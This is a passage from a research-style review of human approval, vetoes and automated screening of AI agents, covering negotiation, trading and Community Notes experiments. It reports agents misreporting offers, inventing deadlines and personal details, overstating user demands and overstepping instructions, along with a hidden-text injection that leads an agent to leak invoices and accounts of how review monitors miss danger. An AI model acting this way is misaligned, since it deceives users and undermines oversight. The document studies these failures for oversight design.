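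The 39% rejection rate for plan review is encouraging, but it does not measure whether people reject the right plans. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite an earlier study by He and colleagues, which found that involving users in planning did not help them trust the agent to the right degree. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. These developers set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results, rather than relying on plan review alone.

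### Clearer information

Giving people better information has stronger support. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to send her auditor only the totals from some invoices. Text hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file. When the agent asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor, the recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless. The user can recognize the problem only if she knows how the agent made the file.

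Each of the four screens went to 20 people, who judged six good requests and six bad ones.

| What the screen showed | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
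| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The last change, which only organized them better, may also have helped, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Better organization made no difference when the problem depended on a chain of several earlier steps, as people approved 7 of 30 such requests with each of the two fullest screens.

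The fullest screen also made people refuse more good requests, which matters a great deal when bad ones are rare. In the earlier example, 2% of proposals are bad, a bad one costs $200, a good one is worth $20 and the user's time is worth $30 an hour. Over 1,000 proposals, replacing the plainest screen with the fullest would stop about six more bad ones, saving roughly $1,230. But it would also block about 57 more good ones, worth $1,140, and add $140 of reading time, leaving the user slightly worse off. If 5% of proposals were bad, she would gain about $1,800. These participants saw bad requests half the time, which may have made them unusually suspicious, and the difference in good requests refused is only seven out of 120. Even so, the calculation suggests using the fullest screen only for risky proposals.

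Clearer summaries can also make people too confident. In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 people a display that listed what the task required, whether the agent had met each requirement, and what it had assumed. People who found an error took 230 seconds on average with this display and 271 with the ordinary one. Overall accuracy barely changed, rising from 73% to 77%. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the small gain came from accepting more correct answers. When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. Green ticks beside the requirements may reassure people even when the agent has ticked one wrongly.

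### Delays

A designer could make users wait before approving an action, or give them a few seconds to cancel it. Yan suggests a short countdown for actions that users can undo, but did not test one. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the hidden mistake and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. This does not show that making people wait helps, because finding and fixing a mistake takes time, and people who have to wait may look at something else.

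There is some evidence that making people think before they see the AI's answer can reduce overreliance on its advice (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021, *To Trust or to Think*). The holiday user, for example, might write down her dates and refund terms before the proposal appears. None of the agent studies above tried this approach.

### Automated screening

Automated screening has the best results, at least when the screener can block an action itself. Anthropic's screener sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. A quick first check wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees. A slower second check of the flagged actions reduced this to 0.4%, but it raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17% in 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than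 the user wanted.

Anthropic found that in the cases the reviewer missed, it had usually recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had already consented. A request to tidy up a proposed code change, for example, does not permit overwriting a shared project's history. The reviewer has to fill the same gaps in the user's instructions as the assistant, and it can also fill them wrongly.

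Data from real use agree with the experiment but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. Another AI model graded the harm, and users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

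Hossain and colleagues offer some support from outside the industry. Their monitor, which tracks where each file came from, detected 89.2% of 120 violations in a simulated test. When it could block actions itself, the share of harmful actions that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. Yan's model flagged every unrequested action, but it could only pass them to the user, who approved nearly half.

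A screener that blocks actions works more like a bound than a veto, because the user never sees what it stops. It can flag a database deletion as harmful without any information about the user, but it can't flag an early flight she would dislike unless she has mentioned that preference. The evidence so far comes from coding and simulated office tasks, and no comparable test covers real purchases. Even so, Anthropic announced on October 22 that automated review would become the default in most Claude apps the following week. It still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when those actions involve high-stakes changes to live computer systems.

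## What a veto gains and costs in negotiation

The experiments in the previous section mostly measured how many bad proposals people let through. In a negotiation, turning down a good proposal can be expensive too, because a deal usually leaves both sides better off than no deal. Economists call their combined gain the surplus. If a user refuses a trade worth $2 to her and $4 to the counterparty, they lose $6 of surplus, of which she would notice at most $2.

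### An adviser, a coach and a delegate

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this cost by having 243 people play a trading game in groups of three. Each player held coloured chips and knew what they were worth to her, but not what they were worth to the others. On each turn, one player offered a trade, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, one of them was picked at random to make the trade. The game lasted nine turns, and players earned an average bonus of $4.50, based on their gains.

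In an example with invented values, a red chip is worth 20 cents to Ann and 80 cents to Ben, and a green chip is worth $1 to Ann and 50 cents to Ben. If Ann swaps one red chip for one green, she gains 80 cents and Ben gains 30 cents. If she swaps seven red for three green, she gains $1.60 and Ben gains $4.10. The one-for-one swap produces only about a fifth of the second trade's total gain, though it looks more even.

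Each group played three games. In each game, all three players could use the same form of help from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. The adviser recommended a move, which the player could accept or change before it took effect, so this was prior approval with editing. The coach commented on a move after the player had drafted it. The delegate made the move itself, and the player could read its reasons but could not veto or change the move. In all three games, players decided on every turn whether to use the AI, so the delegate's authority lasted at most one turn.

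| Form of help | Players who preferred it | Accepted trades | Surplus per accepted trade | Change in group surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | 324 | 2.94 | +0.006 |
| Coach | 15% | 372 | 2.82 | +0.026 |
| Delegate | 19% | 352 | 3.20 | +0.084 |

(The remaining 21% preferred no AI. The last column compares each form of help with groups that had none, on a scale where 1 is the largest surplus the group could have reached.)

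Players preferred the adviser, but groups seem to have earned the most with the delegate. Groups without AI averaged 0.537, so the delegate's gain of 0.084 was about 16%.

The statistical support for that improvement is weak. The uncorrected p-value is 0.033, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time. But the researchers compared three forms of help with the baseline, which gave them three chances to find a difference by luck. Correcting for this raised the p-value to 0.10, above the usual limit of 0.05. In the abstract, they still write that groups "significantly" increased their surplus only with the delegate, but in the results section they more cautiously call the trend suggestive.

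Zhu and colleagues also note that their two estimates for individual players favour the delegate, but both are calculated from the group estimate of 0.084, so they add no independent support. The first, 0.028, is the group estimate divided among three players. The second, 0.043, is 0.028 divided by the share of players who used the delegate to make offers.

Another weakness is that the baseline comes from an earlier experiment, Qian, Zhu and colleagues' *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025). Recruitment, pay and rules were the same, but the players might have differed in other ways. The delegate may well help, but this experiment has not shown that it does.

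### Where the surplus went

The researchers blame a "human filter", by which they mean that people dilute the AI's good proposals by changing, overriding or ignoring them. Players who asked the adviser for an offer changed it 29.4% of the time. About half of those changes made the trade smaller and 37% made it larger, for an average reduction of 0.58 chips. The coach had less influence. Only 30.5% of players changed their offer after its feedback, and players who had already decided whether to accept someone else's offer kept to that decision 96% of the time.

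Reviewing the AI's proposals seems to have reduced surplus only slightly when people used the adviser. Accepted trades that began with the adviser's help produced an average surplus of 3.20, compared with 3.29 for the delegate, and the number of trades was almost the same (158 and 160). Offers players made by hand differed more, producing 2.68 per trade in the adviser games and 3.11 in the delegate games. This difference accounts for more than four-fifths of the gap in surplus per trade. Review cannot have directly reduced the surplus from these offers, because the AI had not proposed them. Players also used the adviser more often than the delegate, for 55% of their offers compared with 48%.

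Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegate's bolder offers improved the market for everyone. In the delegate games, players who never used the delegate for an offer earned 21.6% more than the baseline, though this result did not survive correction either. But the adviser games had just as many good AI trades, and players who went without help in those games gained nothing. The researchers acknowledge that the unaided players in the delegate games may instead have earned more because skilled bargainers chose to make their own offers when the only alternative was to give up control.

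The time limit also put the reviewed modes at a disadvantage. Players had 60 seconds to make an offer, and the model took 10.55 seconds on average to respond. With the adviser, players had to wait for the recommendation, read it and decide. With the coach, they had to write an offer, wait for feedback and then perhaps rewrite it. The delegate made the move itself. The researchers think the time pressure led players in the reviewed modes to make quick moves of their own, and suggest pausing the clock in future experiments. Someone choosing a hotel room usually has more time than that, so prior approval may be less of a disadvantage for her than it was for these players.

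As a compromise, the researchers propose adding a veto window to the delegate, but they did not test one. It might give users more control while preserving the quality of the AI's offers, but it would not improve the offers people wrote themselves, which accounted for most of the gap. They also warn that the benefit shrinks if users feel they have to check every offer.

When a delegate was available, players let it answer other people's offers only 26% of the time, and they used the adviser and the coach for this almost as rarely. A negotiator can veto the counterparty's proposals as well as her own assistant's, and these players seem to have been particularly reluctant to give up their veto over the counterparty's.

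### What the game leaves out

The filter is a defect if surplus is all that matters. In simulations, all-AI groups reached 0.595 of the maximum surplus, compared with 0.537 for people. People often preferred small, even swaps like Ann's one-for-one trade, and Qian and colleagues attribute such concessions to norms of fairness. They also found that negotiators with similar totals can behave very differently, so the total alone is a poor measure of how well someone negotiated.

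Zhu and colleagues also defend the filter. An even swap can show that a person is trustworthy and wants to keep dealing with the other side. Their game gave this no value because the players were strangers who had no business with each other after it ended. But suppose a purchasing manager who orders from the same supplier every month gives up $200 on one order to keep the supplier's goodwill, which saves her $500 a year. She has made a good decision, but an experiment that scored only that order would record a $200 loss.

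Accountability is another reason to keep control. An employee who lets an assistant close a deal may have to defend terms she has never read. If the deal goes wrong, it may be unclear whether she, the assistant or its developer is to blame. She has good reason to accept slightly worse terms in return for knowing what she has agreed to.

These arguments are reasonable, but the experiment doesn't show that the filter protects relationships. The researchers did not measure how evenly the traders split the surplus in each mode, or whether an even offer made anyone more cooperative later. Players also enlarged many of the adviser's trades, which doesn't seem cautious. In this game the filter probably hurt players, if it had any effect. Outside the game, whether it helps depends on how much the user expects to gain from dealing with the same people again.

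The 44% who preferred the adviser may have chosen sensibly. The researchers deliberately did not tell them how good the AI was, so they had a good reason to look at its proposals. Even if the delegate's advantage is real, it was worth less than a dollar to each player in a game, and some people would pay that much for control.

### When the user takes part

The chip game mainly measures how much the group earns together, but a user may care more about her own share, which her involvement might increase. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, compared the same negotiations with and without a user in 11,200 runs across seven games and eight models. In half of the runs, the agent was given its user's preferences in its instructions and bargained alone. In the other half, it had to learn them from the user, could consult her while bargaining, and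 needed her consent to close the deal. Another language model played the user, so the results show how agents treat an involved user but not how real people would behave.

Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average. They opened with more aggressive offers in some games and conceded in smaller steps in most. The gain was largest in a game about the price of a single item (36%) and one about splitting $100 (26%). Earnings did not reliably change in the two games about dividing several kinds of goods, where both sides can benefit from the right trade. This is compatible with the chip game. An involved user may help her agent win a larger share of the surplus without helping the two sides create more of it.

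This gain seems to come more from what the user tells the agent than from her formal power to approve the deal. When the agent needed the simulated user's agreement but she answered every question with "I'll leave it to you", the agent earned no more than it did alone. When she took part only in the conversation before the bargaining, the agent earned 7.0% more than it did alone, about half the full gain.

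The user's involvement also gave the agent someone else to mislead. In 14.3% of the games with a user, the agent misreported the negotiation to her, claimed to have done something it hadn't, or invented a reason to hurry. One agent told its user that the counterparty had offered $52 when the real offer was $48. Another in effect invented a veto window by saying it would finalize the deal unless she objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit. The rates ranged from 50% of games for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

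The user could not see the agents' messages to each other, so she had to judge each deal from her own agent's account. Pan and colleagues found almost no correlation between this misbehaviour and the payout, so a good price does not show that a user's agent was honest with her. Pan and colleagues used another AI model to identify the misbehaviour, so the exact rates deserve some caution.

The agents also exaggerated their users' wishes to the other side. One user described her price as a strong target rather than a minimum, and her agent called it "non-negotiable". Agents turned flexible preferences into fixed demands in 17.35% of runs with a user and 2.92% of those without. A flexible user could lose a deal this way without ever having a proposal to approve or reject.

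### A market with no sign-off

In December 2025, Anthropic ran a market in which a Claude agent traded for each of 69 employees, who could not approve or reject anything. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how the employees listed things they wanted to sell and told Claude what they might buy. Each had a budget of $100 and an interview of less than ten minutes. The agents then spent a week posting goods, haggling and closing deals in a shared chat channel without consulting the employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met afterward to exchange the goods.

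Most participants said they would do it again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. But they were volunteers from the company that makes the agents, and they were trading cheap items with colleagues. Strangers with more at stake might be less pleased. Anthropic says in a footnote that it does not think agents should be deployed this way in the real world.

One participant's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. The purchase matched his taste, but the agent lacked the information that he already had one. Another agent, arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog, claimed to have been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic believes Claude was imitating a person chatting online.

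### Unequal assistants

Anthropic also ran three simulated copies of the real market with the same people and goods. In two of them, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest. Goods were exchanged only under the deals made in the real market, where everyone had Opus, so nobody lost money by having the weaker agent.

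For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was about a fifth of the $12 median price. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Participants with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Anthropic cautions that the price estimates may overstate the model's effect if Opus was also better at choosing which deals to pursue.

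The participants barely noticed the difference between the models. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. These averages could hide unfair deals, because deals that favour one side cancel out deals that favour the other. But the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other also showed no clear preference, with 17 preferring their results with Opus and 11 preferring their results with Haiku. In a group this small, that split could easily be chance, though a moderate difference in satisfaction would also be easy to miss.

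The bike example shows why such a loss is hard to see. Suppose the seller would have accepted anything above $30. She gains $8 at $38 and $35 at $65. Both prices are better than keeping a broken bike, so if her assistant proposes $38, she has a good reason to say yes. Her veto protects her from selling at $25, but she can't tell from the proposal that $38 is too low, because it doesn't include what a better bargainer would have got. If the buyer has the stronger assistant, the two agents may agree on $38 without anyone lying or breaking a limit.

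Telling the weaker agent to bargain harder made little difference here. Participants who had asked for aggressive bargaining did not pay significantly less. Their goods sold for about $6 more, but nearly all of that came from higher asking prices, which were about $26 higher on average. Anthropic notes that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found instead that people's instructions and personal characteristics did affect how well their agents did. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) also cites their study as evidence that results still differ substantially between people when agents do the bargaining. How much a user can achieve through instructions remains uncertain, and probably depends on the market and on what she tells the agent.

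### What a veto could have caught

Suppose each of these users had been able to reject the final deal.

| What went wrong | What the user would have needed to see | Could she have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| A second identical snowboard | The item | Yes, at a glance |
| A bike sold for $38 | What a stronger agent could get | Not from the proposal alone |
| About two fewer deals | The deals her agent failed to make | No, because she had nothing to reject |
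| Invented details about her life | Her agent's messages | Only by reading them before they went out |
| A $48 offer reported as $52 | The counterparty's actual offer | Yes, if the screen showed it |

The snowboard is the easiest case because the user knew something the agent did not. A good screen could also have exposed the misreported offer. If ordinary code copied the price and terms directly from the counterparty's offer, the user would not have to rely on her agent's summary. A false statement about her life is different because it may already have influenced the other side by the time she sees a deal.

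Approving the final deals in Anthropic's market would have taken little effort. Each of the 186 deals involved two people, so the week would have required 372 approvals, or five to six per participant. That is far below the 50 requests after which Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of dangerous commands. But either person could reject a good deal by mistake. If each wrongly refused 6% of them, as people did with necessary actions in Yan's study of everyday errands, about 12% of good deals would fail. Sellers might also lose buyers while waiting for an answer.

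A second experiment suggests that mistakes like the snowboard may be common. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and let an agent trade for them. To test the agents, participants also ranked ten books. An agent agreed with its user about which of two books was better 61% of the time. Chance would give 50%, though Anthropic calls the result surprisingly good after such a short chat. The market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about their users, and less because of how they traded.

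A reader can often tell from the cover that a book doesn't interest her, so showing it to her before the swap would be an easy way to supply some of the missing information. This would help less with an agent that negotiates poorly. When Anthropic reran the market with other models and instructions, the choice of model affected the agents' negotiating results more than the instructions did.

To judge a price, the user needs a comparison from outside the negotiation, such as recent sales of similar bikes or an estimate from another assistant. She could then use it to set a minimum of $60 before the bargaining starts. That would rule out the $38 sale, but the bike would go unsold if she overestimated what buyers would pay.

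## When an AI drafts a proposal for a whole group

A purchase needs the consent of two parties, but some proposals affect many more people. Suppose ten flat owners ask an AI system to draft a plan for replacing their building's broken lift. The system works for all of them, so they need a rule for whose refusal counts.

### Whose refusal counts

Under unanimity, the plan takes effect only if all ten owners accept it, so any one of them can veto it. Under majority rule, any six can overrule the other four. A third rule requires a majority in each of two opposed camps, such as five owners who live in the building and five who rent out their flats. Under a right to opt out, the plan applies only to those who accept it.

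Unanimity becomes harder to reach as a group grows. If each of ten people independently has a 90% chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that all ten accept is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. With twenty people, it is 12%. For ten people to have a 90% chance of agreeing, each would need a 99% chance of accepting.

The table shows how often a plan would pass in a group with five people in each camp.

| Rule | Everyone 90% likely to accept | One camp 90% likely, the other 30% | What the rule protects |
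|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 35% | 0.1% | Each member, from a plan she thinks is worse than the fallback |
| Majority of the ten | 99.8% | 66% | The group, from obstruction by a few |
| Majority in each camp | 98% | 16% | Each camp, from domination by the other |
| Right to opt out | 9 people take part on average | 6 people take part on average | Each member, from duties she did not accept |

These figures assume that people decide independently. In practice, one bad clause may lead several people to refuse. Refusals then cluster, and the chance of unanimous agreement is above 35%. A majority in each camp can still impose a plan on a minority in either camp.

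### Compensation, opt-outs and holdouts

Suppose the lift costs $20,000, or $2,000 per owner. Each of the nine upstairs owners values it at $3,000, and the ground-floor owner has no use for it. The group gains $7,000 overall, but she loses $2,000. Under majority rule, the others would outvote her. If everyone had to agree, she would refuse, and each of the others would miss a gain of $1,000.

A side payment can solve this. If the upstairs owners cover her share, each pays $222 more and still gains $778, and she loses nothing. But her veto allows her to ask for more. The other nine would give up as much as $9,000 in total for the plan to go ahead, so she might demand $5,000 for her vote. An upstairs owner could also hold out by claiming that she always takes the stairs. If two owners each insist on gaining $4,000, their demands exceed the total gain of $7,000, and the plan fails even though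 everyone could have benefited. The AI system cannot observe what the lift is worth to anyone, and if it gives discounts to owners who object, others have a reason to object too.

A right to opt out weakens a holdout because the others can go ahead without her. This works for a lift that needs a key if at least seven owners take part. Seven would pay $2,857 each, which is still worthwhile, but six would pay $3,333, which is not. The right to opt out works badly for a leaking roof, because an owner who refuses to pay for the repair stays dry anyway.

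The system can also revise the plan after a refusal. Suppose nine owners accept and one refuses. If a new draft has a 50% chance of winning her over and a 2% chance of losing each of the others, all ten accept it with probability 0.5 × 0.98⁹, or 42%. The new draft is more likely to be accepted if she explains her objection and the change leaves the others only slightly worse off.

Members who consult their own assistants may be harder to satisfy. In the three-person bargaining experiment described earlier, Zhu and colleagues found that players who used the AI adviser accepted 40.3% of other people's offers, while players in the same games who did not use it accepted 49.8%. At those rates, the chance that three people would all accept an offer falls from about 12% without the adviser to 7% with it. But the players chose when to consult the adviser, so they may have used it more often for poor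 offers.

### How an AI-written note reaches the public

The social network X has tested a version of the cross-camp rule on a large scale. Its Community Notes system adds short corrections to posts and shows a note to everyone only if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful. AI systems have written some of these notes since September 2025. Unlike the lift, a note costs nobody money, but it changes how readers see a post, and the post's author cannot veto it.

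Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the process in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI and built its largest AI writer, the Community Writer.

1. Users ask for a note on a post, or ask X's chatbot Grok whether the post is true. X puts these posts into four feeds, ranging from about 430 a day with the most requests to about 24,000 with the fewest.
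2. An AI writer picks a post, researches it and submits a note with sources. Anyone can run such a writer, but it must first pass automated quality checks on 50 notes.
3. Human contributors see that an AI wrote the note. They rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful.
4. An algorithm looks for agreement among people who usually disagree. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings to be accepted and about five to be rejected.
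5. An accepted note appears under the post. Until then, the fallback is the post without that note, so silence counts as no.

The algorithm works by trying to predict each rating as a sum of four parts:

overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The algorithm estimates each rater's viewpoint from their past ratings and publishes notes with a high enough helpfulness score. Suppose 80 of 100 raters lean left and 20 lean right. If every left-leaning rater likes a note and every right-leaning rater dislikes it, the note has 80% support, but the algorithm attributes most of that support to the note's slant. A note that 70% of each group likes has less total support but a better chance of being published.

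X also rewards AI writers for predicting what raters will accept, by letting those with a higher hit rate submit more notes. The hit rate is the number of a writer's notes that raters accept, minus the number they reject, divided by its total. A writer with a hit rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500. The Community Writer also checks ratings every minute and can delete a note that seems likely to fail. It sometimes does this after only three ratings, so a few early raters can end a proposal before most others see it.

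### How often raters accept AI-written notes

The newest figures, from Miller and colleagues, cover four weeks in June 2026. Raters accepted the Community Writer's notes on 7.9% to 10.5% of the posts for which it submitted one, depending on the feed. Three independent studies cover earlier periods. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analyses notes up to early May. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the R Street Institute, a policy research organization, covers the first seven months. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its notes with human notes on the same posts.

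| Period | Study | AI-written notes shown | Human-written notes shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Miller and colleagues | 7.9–10.5% (Community Writer only) | No directly comparable figure |
| February–May 2026 | De and colleagues | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| September 2025–March 2026 | R Street Institute | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| November 2025–January 2026 | Li and Bakker | 13.1% (one writer) | 18.0% |

The studies cover different writers, and the number of AI notes grew enormously while volunteers still had to rate them all, so the lower rates for 2026 do not show that AI notes got worse.

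The human writers in Li and Bakker's study did better partly because they had a head start. AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, and on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The typical human note received 51 ratings and the typical AI note 22, and the algorithm gives lower scores to notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had slightly higher helpfulness scores.

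Most of the notes that fail are never rejected outright. In the R Street data, raters rejected only 2.3% of AI notes, while 71.5% were still waiting for a verdict. Among notes with a verdict, raters accepted 88.8% of the AI ones and 68.5% of the human ones. R Street estimates that if raters reviewed the neglected AI notes, the share shown would rise from 18.0% to 37.7%. That estimate is probably too high, because it assumes the neglected notes are as good as the rated ones, and contributors may skip notes they don't find useful.

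The studies did not establish which notes were false, so these figures do not measure what share of false notes the raters caught. In the R Street data, about half of the "not helpful" ratings of AI notes included the complaint that the post needed no note. One AI writer correctly identified the origin of a meme character but missed that the post was a joke. The raters preferred the fallback to an accurate but pointless correction, a judgment a fact-checker could not have made for them.

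### When the AI revises a rejected note

In February 2026, X added a system that revises its own proposals. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026) describes how Grok drafts a "Collaborative Note" and contributors rate it and suggest changes. A rejection prompts Grok to consider a new version.

De and colleagues studied every version of these notes up to May 5, a total of 19,146 versions on 10,600 posts. Later versions scored higher than first drafts on average, though many notes got worse before they got better. Grok adopted 37.7% of the suggestions that criticized sources, but only 1.2% of those that expressed a personal value judgment. A contributor who objects on values therefore has little influence on the revision, though she can still vote against it.

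Despite the revisions, raters accepted only 1.8% of collaborative notes. Even if each accepted version belonged to a different post, only about 3% of the posts would have received an accepted note. Collaborative notes often covered posts that had no other note, so some may have been harder to write.

They also had too few raters. The median collaborative note had five across all its versions, compared with 12 for an ordinary AI note and 23 for a human one. Only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version rated the second, and 21.7% rated the fifth. A revision on X may therefore address objections from people who never see it and then draw new ones, whereas in the lift example the same ten owners vote on both the old and new drafts.

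### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which an AI system called the Habermas Machine drafted statements of shared opinion. Participants first wrote their own views on a social or political question. A language model used these to draft group statements, and a second model, trained on people's earlier judgments, ranked the drafts by how much the group was likely to approve of them. Participants then criticized a statement, and the system used their critiques to revise it. According to the paper's structured abstract, the goal was to maximize the group's approval ratings.

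The experiments had 5,734 participants. Tessler and colleagues report that participants preferred the AI's statements to those written by human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were also less divided after the process, which did not happen when people simply shared their opinions.

But ranking statements does not give people a binding veto. Someone who dislikes every statement still has to put one of them first, and her ranking cannot stop the winner from becoming the group's statement. Because a ranking only compares proposals with each other, it doesn't show whether she prefers the fallback to all of them, which would be her reason to veto. For example, all ten owners might prefer the AI's lift plan to one written by a human mediator, and the ground-floor owner would still refuse to pay $2,000 for either.

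*Computation and Deliberation*, a blog post at Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistical findings but argues that AI should also strengthen relationships among the people deliberating. This matters for the flat owners, who have to live together whatever the plan contains.

### AI mediators and the power to walk away

A mediator helps people settle a dispute but cannot impose a settlement. With two parties, any settlement must be unanimous, since either can walk away. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) tested whether AI mediators help in a simulated dispute over a basketball jersey. The seller had refused a refund, and both sides had posted bad reviews of each other. A person played the seller and GPT-4o played the buyer. After eight messages, either side could propose a final deal or walk away.

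| Mediator | Disputes | Settled | Ended in a walk-away |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI (GPT-5) | 55 | 52.7% | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 45.8% | 54.2% |
| Human volunteer from a paid crowd-work site | 50 | 42.0% | 58.0% |

The AI mediator had the highest settlement rate, but the differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). The data are compatible with the AI's settlement rate being anywhere from about 8 percentage points lower than the human mediators' rate to about 30 points higher. The human mediators were also novices, so the experiment does not compare AI with professionals.

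The AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. One suggestion was that the buyer return the jersey for a full refund and pay the postage, and that both sides post neutral updates to their reviews. Negative emotion in the seller's messages also fell after the AI spoke, though another language model measured the emotion. When the two sides had different priorities, the AI seemed to help them find more valuable deals, but the evidence was borderline (p = 0.056).

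The walk-away rate measures how many disputes ended without a deal, not how many of the mediator's suggestions the parties refused. For example, a seller could ignore three suggestions and accept the fourth without raising the rate. Other recent studies offer less evidence on settlement. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) had 38 students prepare for a roommate dispute with an AI or human mediator, and measured their trust, confidence and readiness. *ProMediate* (2025) tested AI mediators in larger groups, but a language model played all the people, so they had nothing to lose by agreeing. Such simulations can still help developers find faults in a mediator.

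### Whether people are free to refuse

Someone with a formal veto may lose something by using it. In Hale and Gratch's experiment, a seller who walked away gave up a bonus of up to $3.00; base pay was $3.50. A volunteer who rejects a Community Note loses nothing, and she rates under a pseudonym, which makes it harder for others to pressure her.

The ground-floor owner has no such protection when ten neighbours discuss the lift in the hallway. A unanimity rule gives her more formal power than any other rule would, but it also makes her the one person denying everyone else a lift. A secret ballot would help, but if nobody knows who objected, nobody can compensate her or change the plan to suit her. The AI system could collect objections privately and pass on only the reasons. In a group this small, though, a reason like "I never use the lift" would identify her.

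Deadlines matter too, because if the flat owners used a veto window, a neighbour on holiday could miss it and return to a $2,000 bill. Community Notes avoids this problem by requiring approval, but approval takes time. In the R Street data, the median time to a verdict, among AI notes that got one, was six hours, and the post could spread uncorrected in the meantime.

A proposal can have effects even if it is never approved. In October 2025, an AI-written draft note on X claimed that a video of a protest in Boston dated from 2017. The video was new, and raters never approved the note. X shows drafts only to certain users, but according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), screenshots of the draft spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post that he later deleted. A private draft of the lift plan that lists what each owner would pay could cause similar trouble.

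People who can only say yes or no depend on whoever chooses what to propose, as in the agenda-setter model discussed earlier. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible Community Notes on X, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. By June, the Community Writer alone wrote 52% of visible notes. Its software discards most possible notes before any rater can judge them. In the largest feed, it considered 682,889 posts over four weeks, drafted notes for 76,787 and submitted notes for 8,981. Raters accepted notes on 946 of those posts.

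Contributors have some protection against this power, because they can write rival notes and use requests to influence which posts reach the AI. Among posts with an accepted note in June, 42% had no human proposal. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that people were satisfied with the AI's note. Some probably were, but others may not have seen the post or had time to write an alternative.

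## Who bears the loss when a limit fails

Suppose a user tells her assistant to buy a used laptop for no more than $500. The assistant agrees to pay $700 to a small shop that doesn't know about the limit. If the deal stands, the user pays $200 more than she allowed. If it doesn't, the shop may have turned away another buyer for nothing. Either might try to recover the loss from the company that supplies the assistant.

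### A cap the seller cannot see

If the user had sent a human buyer, the answer would depend on his authority. His actual authority is what she has allowed, which here ends at $500. His apparent authority is what the shop reasonably believes she has allowed, as long as that belief comes from something she said or did. If she has paid this shop for the same buyer's $800 purchases before, the shop can reasonably assume that he may spend $700, and the contract binds her despite the cap. If the shop has only the buyer's word that he may spend $700, he has no apparent authority and she normally owes nothing.

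A person who buys something for a user and disobeys her instructions also risks his own money. The user could claim her loss from him. If the contract did not bind her, the shop could usually claim from him instead, for claiming authority he didn't have. Nobody can sue an AI assistant, so any such claim has to go to the company behind it.

The law is unsettled because software is not a legal agent. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American common law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. On that view, the $700 offer is the user's own message and can bind her even if the shop has never dealt with her. She could plead mistake, but courts seldom release someone from a contract over a mistake that the other side had no reason to notice. Some scholars want to apply the rules on authority to AI by analogy, which would help her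 against a shop she had never dealt with. Busch (2026), in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, finds that EU consumer law offers little guidance on who should bear the loss when an agent exceeds a spending limit.

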